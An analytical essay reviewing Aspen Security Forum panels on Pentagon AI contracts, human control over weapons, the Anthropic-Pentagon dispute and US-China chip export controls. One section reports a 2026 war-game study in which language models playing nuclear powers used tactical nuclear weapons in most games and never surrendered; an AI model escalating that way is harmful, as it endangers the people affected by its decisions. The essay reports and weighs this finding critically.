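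Mulligan and Chhabra both wanted soldiers and analysts to use AI. "You don't get fit by reading about working out," Mulligan said. Chhabra had noticed that use spread fastest when the commander of a region or a major force started using the software and told everyone else to do so. Neither thought a chatbot would change much by itself. Mulligan wanted custom models trained on government data for jobs that have no commercial market, and Chhabra wanted units to redesign their missions around the technology. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Resilience in the Face of Transformation* (2024), Army Secretary Christine Wormuth described a more modest use, saying the Army was already using predictive software to work out which supplies Ukraine would need.

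Mulligan said the biggest risk from AI was "keeping on doing things the same way," and that this worried her more than anything else. The remark is a little less sweeping in context, since the moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, had asked whether AI could help the Pentagon pass an audit for the first time, and Mulligan was talking about the money wasted on dull office work. It is hard to accept as a ranking of all AI's risks, because a government can recover from waste but may not recover from an engineered pandemic, and she did not compare the two.

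She also said that people had left a "defensive crouch." When she joined OpenAI a year and a half earlier, she said, they talked about risk nearly all the time, but now they worried about missing the opportunity. That may well be true of her own meetings, but speakers at Aspen were already calling for speed in 2023. Smith told the audience that year that the race to put AI to use mattered at least as much as the race to build it, and Mark Esper, the former defense secretary, complained that the military was not moving fast enough.

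### Contracts without requirements

Three days before the panel, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the contracts were for developing AI agents for national security work, but the department did not specify the missions. xAI received its contract days after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler."

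Mulligan praised Pentagon officials for admitting that they did not know what they needed and asking the labs to help them find out. Normally the Pentagon works out its requirements in secret and then asks industry to meet them. Chhabra called the new approach the right one, and he liked a new Army unit that brings in technologists as lieutenant colonels to do similar work. OpenAI's product chief was one of the unit's first four members. The approach makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it also lets the labs help decide what the Pentagon should want from them. Without requirements, the Pentagon also has little to test their products against. It had withdrawn its speakers that week, so nobody on stage could give its view.

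OpenAI was already working with the national laboratories. Mulligan said it had placed its model weights on a classified government supercomputer, the first time they had left the company's own infrastructure. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. She hoped the model would help scientists certify each year that the nuclear stockpile still works, so the country could continue to avoid test explosions. The company cannot easily switch off a copy on a closed network or monitor it for misuse, so it has to rely more on the contract.

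Mulligan thought the government was struggling because no technology this consequential had ever before come "exclusively" from private companies. She said officials had been involved in electricity, nuclear technology, CRISPR gene editing, GPS and the internet. Nuclear weapons, GPS and the internet began as defense projects, but private investors paid for Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York in 1882, and Washington became a major supplier of power only in the 1930s. The electrical safety rules she credited to government partnership also began largely with private groups. Insurers, engineers and other trade groups produced the first national electrical code in 1897, and cities and states later wrote it into law.

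"Exclusively" is also too strong for AI, because federal agencies have paid for research on it since the 1960s. Her narrower point is better supported, since private companies do build today's frontier models, mostly with private money. Walker had said in 2024 that the government did two-thirds of American research and development in the 1960s and that companies now did 80 percent. Mulligan concluded that officials should be able to look "under the hood" of new models before release, which at the time happened only when people like her and Chhabra arranged it. Manuel, who wanted models tested before release, would probably have agreed.

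### How much to delegate

Everyone on these panels wanted the armed forces to use more AI, but they disagreed about how much it should decide. Smith would let it act alone in cyber defense, where attacks move too quickly for people to respond. Asked about the battlefield, Mulligan said "I would advise that we not start there," and suggested military hospitals and research on brain injuries instead. She said the models needed more testing before anyone relied on them in combat. She also said that mass surveillance and taking humans out of critical decisions were things "we aren't in the business of doing right now," though she would not promise that this would last.

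Mulligan's advice and Petraeus's forecast could both be right, because armies under pressure from an enemy may hand decisions to AI even when it would be wiser to wait.

In the Aspen Security Forum's *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2023), Esper tried to set the level of human control by type of weapon, though he distrusted hard and fast rules. He accepted a person on the loop for a ship defending itself with a weapon such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but wanted a person in the loop for nuclear decisions. A president might also have only minutes to decide, so the two cases differ in the harm a mistake could do rather than in speed. In 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of decoy metal strips and hit the battleship *Missouri* without killing anyone.

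Smith's exception looks less safe by the same standard. On the morning of the 2024 cyber panel, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, stopping flights and hotel key machines. The defensive software had acted everywhere at once, before anyone could notice the error. The failure involved neither an attacker nor generative AI.

A drone that hunts soldiers falls between a Phalanx and a nuclear missile. It has to distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is surrendering, which the Phalanx never has to do. Manuel said in 2023 that the United States was "holding the line" on keeping a human in the loop, but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which can leave the final choice of target to a machine.

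Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, preferred norms to a treaty because nobody yet had a good way to verify what an AI system does. In February 2023 she had announced a declaration on responsible military AI that included a commitment to human involvement in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already accepted that principle, but the version of the declaration that other countries joined that November omitted the commitment.

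Manuel considered the nuclear commitment a small start, but the one most likely to win agreement. She recalled that the first American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, made in 1946, failed and that no real treaty followed until 1963. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, although their statement included no way to check compliance.

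### War games that go nuclear

In 2025, Emma Belcher, president of the anti-nuclear foundation Ploughshares, told Mulligan that recent studies had found that war games relying on AI escalated to nuclear use disproportionately often. She suspected a bias in the data and algorithms. Mulligan, who did not know the studies, answered that OpenAI had hosted a war game in Aspen just before the Forum and "it didn't lead to that outcome." She then moved on to the nuclear stockpile. One game is very little evidence, particularly when the audience has not heard how it worked or what part AI played.

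In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a larger test, *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered, even when losing badly.

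These results support Belcher's concern, but with a large reservation because no people played under the same rules. It is therefore hard to know how much of the escalation came from the models and how much came from the game being about nuclear crises. Also, no government proposes to let a chatbot launch missiles.

The results matter more for Esper's 2023 recommendation that AI search the roughly 20 terabytes of data the Pentagon produces each day for signs that an enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. A person would still decide. But the moderator, David Sanger, pointed out that such tools shorten the time for deciding, since the enemy may have them too. A president with only a few minutes to consider an alarming AI assessment would still make the decision, but might not be in a position to disagree with the assessment.

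### The contracts in 2026

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), based on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the 2025 contracts produced the prototypes for AI tools the Pentagon now uses on its classified networks. The contracts covered "warfighting" and automated decision-making as well as logistics, so the Pentagon did not share Mulligan's preference for starting elsewhere. It also wanted OpenAI to supply a tool with "minimal refusal rates," according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A soldier has lawful reasons to ask about explosives, and a model that refuses to answer is useless to him, but refusals are also one of the main safeguards in the public versions.

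Anthropic's contract broke down over lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Mulligan had said the labs were not in the business of either, and Anthropic still prohibited both, though it had loosened its terms for national security customers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused on February 26, according to the summary of a later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On March 3 Hegseth declared the company's AI a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

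Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions might make a model stop working during an operation. Both worries are reasonable, but allowing "any lawful use" does little to address Anthropic's, because no American law bans autonomous weapons.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called them "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She found that the government had punished the company for its views on safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, by two votes to one, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13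 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thought in November that the court probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon spent months replacing Anthropic's models, which it was already using. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael regretted that the Pentagon had ever depended on a single model. He said users of Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

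*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on August 31 on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring a piece of work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The Pentagon was also teaching sailors to build AI agents. But another official could not build agents on the portal or connect it to an inbox, and said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude.

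## Competition with China and the dispute over chip controls

Chhabra wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly because he feared that China would do it first. Most speakers at Aspen who argued for speed shared that fear, but they disagreed about how far the United States should also try to slow China down.

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Companies needed a license to sell China the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100, and officials would normally refuse it. The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips, since China could otherwise have replaced the imports with its own. The official reason was that China could use such chips and supercomputers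 for military purposes, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. A company with slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and better engineering to get the same result. The disadvantage grows if American chips keep improving and Chinese ones do not.

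Six days after issuing the rules, the department said it wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible," a phrase that Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) traces to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor. A policy with that aim can succeed while Chinese AI keeps improving, as long as it would have improved faster without the controls. Speakers at Aspen often didn't separate whether Chinese AI was improving from whether the controls had slowed it, so a good Chinese model seemed to prove that the controls had failed.

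### Manuel and the ambassador, July 2023

Manuel doubted that the controls would even slow China much. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2023, she said some people in Washington seemed to believe that the United States could "export control our way out of this problem." She thought some restrictions were right and that the United States clearly led in large language models. But the publisher Elsevier counted four Chinese companies among the world's top ten in AI research, and Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, was improving every month.

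This was weak evidence about rules that were nine months old. Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought earlier, or the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia had slowed down just enough to sell legally. Manuel also said the government had tightened the limits on Nvidia a couple of weeks before. The government was still considering this and didn't do it until October.

On the same day, Xie Feng, China's new ambassador, complained of reports that more limits were coming. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Xie Feng* (2023), he compared the controls to a swimming race in which one side has to wear outdated swimwear while the other wears a Speedo. He accused the United States of "trying to win by keeping China out," and gave the treatment of Huawei as an example. He was right, but China is open to the same charge because it has kept Google's search engine and Facebook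 out of its own market for more than a decade.

Xie said Beijing would respond, though it hoped to "say goodbye to the Iron Curtain, as well as the Silicon Curtain," as quoted in Fox Business' *China doesn’t want trade war with US but will retaliate*. China had just announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Two years later it limited exports of other minerals, to much greater effect.

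Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, answered the swimming comparison the next day in the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2023). He said that countries come to the Olympics with different equipment and that none has a duty to help a rival compete. Kristen Silverberg of the Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large American companies, was more worried about where the controls would end and thought the administration still needed a principle for setting that limit. The administration said it wanted to withhold military technology without harming ordinary trade, but the same advanced chip can serve a hospital or a missile program, and China deliberately merges civilian and military research.

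### Cooperation on shared dangers

Xie also named AI and quantum technology, in a single clause, as areas where the two countries could cooperate. He then proposed starting with easier things, such as more passenger flights and simpler visas.

Joseph Nye, who shared the panel with Froman, made a better case for cooperation. He said military rivalry was close to zero-sum, but governments could not handle climate change or pandemics by seeking power over one another. He did not include AI among those problems, though some of its risks belong there. A terrorist who designs a pathogen with an American model could threaten Shanghai as easily as Chicago.

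The two governments made little progress on AI. They held their first formal talks on it in Geneva in May 2024, and two months later Manuel said the talks were going less well than the renewed contacts between the two militaries. Froman had described one obstacle in 2023, saying that China made cooperation on climate change depend on American concessions over Taiwan and the South China Sea. China could easily make cooperation on AI safety depend on concessions over chips.

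Manuel still saw some hope in July 2025, because the Chinese scientists she met were also deeply worried about AI's risks. Michael Pillsbury of the Heritage Foundation, a well-known China hawk, wanted nuclear talks to cover AI too. At the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2025), held that December, he said it was extremely important to keep AI out of decisions about incoming missiles. He said the people in charge of nuclear forces disagreed because they thought AI could help them tell a real attack from a false alarm. Esper had recommended a similar use of AI in 2023.

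### The small yard, July 2024

By 2024 the Biden administration was describing its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence." Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the controls, defended the policy in the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* (2024). He said the yard held only a handful of chips especially good for training large AI models, and the machines needed to make them. China could buy most other chips without a license.

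The moderator, Demetri Sevastopulo of the Financial Times, asked about Huawei, which had released a phone with an advanced Chinese chip while the US commerce secretary was visiting China in 2023. Estevez said the controls were not a dam. The phone's chip was worse than the one in Huawei's 2019 phone, he said, and he would "take that as a success." Huawei's AI chip, the Ascend 910B, concerned him more. He thought it was decent, though not quite as good as an A100, and said Huawei made it by brute force, using subsidies and accepting costs that no ordinary business would.

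Estevez defended the chip controls as a way to delay China, but said delay would not be enough unless American companies kept improving too. He also said that his budget had been flat since 2010 and that he wanted another $75 million a year, plus $100 million for a computer system to track which licenses his office had granted to whom.

Schmidt, who in 2022 had wanted the United States and China to warn each other of AI surprises, was now delighted with the chip controls. He said American chips were two to three times as powerful as the best China could get, and that the gap would grow to five times with Nvidia's next chip, Blackwell, and then to ten. He praised officials for finding a choke point in ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. He also said only two Chinese companies, Alibaba and ByteDance, were still training significant models.

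Schmidt's ratios compared individual chips and left out how many each country had and how well its engineers used them. Four months later he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind. He said that limiting hardware "worked for a while," but that Chinese companies had apparently assembled enough chips anyway, The Harvard Crimson reported. A lead about to grow to tenfold should not vanish in four months, so at least one of his judgments was much too confident.

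Sevastopulo also raised an objection that Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, had made in the Aspen Security Forum's *Semiconductors and National Security* (2023). Gelsinger said that China accounted for 25 to 30 percent of semiconductor exports, and that companies without that market would build fewer factories and do less research. Estevez admitted the controls cost companies revenue, but he put national security first. Schmidt thought Nvidia's success disproved the objection, since it had recently become the most valuable company in the world. Manuel pointed out that the complaint came from the makers of chip machinery, and Schmidt conceded that they had lost sales.

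Manuel supported some controls but thought they were the less important half of a strategy. She said that a runner can win by hobbling the other runner or by running faster, and that Congress was neglecting the second. It had authorized about $175 billion for basic research but provided far less.

Stephen Biegun, who was deputy secretary of state in Trump's first term, warned that controls would not help American companies if European, Japanese or Korean competitors took over their Chinese customers. He also thought that two economies that need each other have more to lose from a war. Chinese officials had told him privately that they accepted national security controls in principle, because China had its own, but feared that the range of restricted technologies would keep growing. Their complaint was milder than Xie's and quite close to Silverberg's.

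### Rice and the democratic advantage

Rice explained at the Aspen Security Forum later that week why it mattered who won. If AI goes wrong in America, she said, reporters, congressional hearings and whistleblowers will expose the problem, and "I can guarantee you that won't happen in Beijing." She asked the audience to imagine that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union had been first to build nuclear weapons.

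Reporters have exposed a good deal about American AI. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticize the company, which soon dropped the practice. The Intercept later sued to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts. It seems unlikely that a Chinese newspaper would expose a Chinese AI company in this way or sue the military for its contracts.

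Rice's nuclear example weakens her argument. The United States built the bomb in secret, without telling most of Congress. Doctors in the program injected hospital patients with plutonium, and a newspaper first published the patients' names in 1993. Democracies in a race also have reasons to hide their mistakes. Rice also wanted Congress to avoid rules that would slow the companies down, but exposing a fault does little good if nobody can make a company fix it.

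Rice then said that China "can't do generative AI" because it had been denied the chips, though she expected it to catch up eventually. Her claim about generative AI was already wrong, since Baidu had released Ernie more than a year earlier. Three days before Rice spoke, Schmidt had named two Chinese companies that were training large models.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, was also not on Schmidt's list. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

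DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls were useless. The company said it had trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China until October 2023. Clever engineering partly compensated for the slower chips, but a company with better chips would have needed less of it. Rice's argument would have been stronger if she had said that the shortage made generative AI harder for China.

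### Neck and neck

At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, Manuel said, "I think this is the year that the Chinese achieve parity with us." She said China had DeepSeek and probably 15 other exceptional models. Walker called the race "neck and neck," but then said the American lead had shrunk from years to months. A lead of a few months could still matter a great deal if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, as Schmidt had argued at Harvard.

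Walker's second description has proved more accurate than Manuel's forecast. In late 2026 the strongest models were still American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. If China did reach parity in 2025, it did not keep it. Chinese companies do, however, make the best models that anyone can download.

Walker also cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China led in 57 of 64 critical technologies, while the United States led in 60 of them in 2003. The institute counts highly cited research papers, so its figures are a better guide to who does the most influential research than to who makes the best products.

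Walker thought that using AI widely mattered as much as inventing it. Americans invented television, he said, but other countries ended up making the sets. He said 200,000 Chinese companies and about 600 million Chinese people were already using AI, and he recommended a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how technologies spread through an economy. Ding is less gloomy than Walker was and thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

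Manuel said that every Chinese schoolchild would have AI lessons from September 1. Schools in Beijing introduced them that month, for at least eight hours a year, but the national target was 2030.

The United States and China also compete over whose models are used abroad. Charlie Dent, a former Republican congressman, said at the Aspen Security Forum that DeepSeek might not be the best technology "but maybe it's good enough." Mulligan worried that developers in poorer countries would build on free Chinese models and adopt the values built into them. Chip controls do little to prevent this, because a lab needs to train a model only once before the whole world can download it.

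### Power and people

On the panel with Dent and Mulligan, Chhabra said the competition "boils down to chips, talent, and energy," and that the United States should do everything it could in all three. He expected both parties to support export controls. His employer, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back Chinese labs that it competes with.

Chhabra said China had added about 400 gigawatts of power capacity the year before and the United States about 56. His figures are roughly right. Chinese official statistics show about 430 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, and the Energy Information Administration counted about 49 in the United States, excluding small rooftop solar systems. More than four-fifths of the Chinese total was wind and solar, which generate much less electricity over a year than they would at full capacity, but solar panels and batteries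 also made up most of the American total. The month Chhabra spoke, Anthropic estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

Plentiful power can make up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips. In April 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it did less than twice the computing of Nvidia's comparable system and used almost four times the electricity. That inefficiency is more tolerable in China, which adds 400 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, than in Virginia, where data centers wait years for a grid connection. Manuel described driving through a rural province in southern China and seeing whole mountains covered in solar panels, which she said powered data centers for Huawei and Tencent.

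Makanju said in 2024 that China produced more AI researchers than any other country and that half of them worked in the United States. In 2025, Dent was hearing from universities that Europe was trying to recruit their best people after changes to American visas and research grants. China may also depend less on foreign training than it used to. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of the company's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

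### The H20 goes back on sale

Chhabra made his case for controls the same week the Trump administration loosened them. Nvidia announced that it expected licenses to resume H20 chip sales to China, which the government had halted in April. Nvidia had designed the H20 in response to the tighter limits of 2023. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the researcher Lennart Heim called this a typical game, because each new limit leads to chips designed to fall just under it. The H20 was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models, but its fast memory made it good at running them.

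In the Aspen Security Forum's *The China Challenge* on July 16, 2025, Biegun noted that the change had come with no justification. He inferred a trade in which China would ease its restrictions on critical minerals and industrial magnets, and the United States would freeze its technology controls and withdraw some of them. Xie's promise to respond had turned out to be serious.

Elizabeth Economy, who had advised the Commerce Department under Biden, said his administration had never treated export controls as negotiable, because they concerned national security. Her objection is strong, because if Washington will trade a control for magnets, Beijing has a reason to withhold something else. But American carmakers needed the magnets immediately, and Economy did not say how she would have obtained them.

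Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the sales by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as both a bargaining chip and a disagreement about what controls are for. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, which suggests they understood Lutnick's plan.

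In December 2025 the administration went further and said it would approve sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Two days later, Manuel called this a mistake. She thought Chinese models were about even with American ones, but the United States had a real lead in the most advanced chips and should deny China both the chips and the machines that make them. She said the Chinese would take what they could get and keep racing to replace it. She defended controls more firmly than she had in 2023, though she still believed that slowing a rival achieved little compared with advancing faster.

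The terms of sale, published in the Federal Register (2026) that January, cap shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States. This limit is generous because Nvidia sells so many chips at home. The rule also requires Chinese buyers to keep unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely.

### Rented chips

Remote access had become one of the largest gaps in the controls. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company needs a license to buy advanced chips even for a subsidiary abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). But for years such a company could rent time on Nvidia chips that someone else owned in a data center outside China. The screening required in January did not cover this practice because it applied only to chips exported to China.

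Smuggling is a separate problem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of it. That December, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million in Nvidia chips. Catching smugglers takes money that Estevez said he lacked.

Even with these gaps, the controls hurt Chinese labs. In July 2024, the month Rice spoke, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. He was describing his own company, so this is good evidence that controls can slow a Chinese lab. But DeepSeek released R1 six months later and has kept releasing models since.
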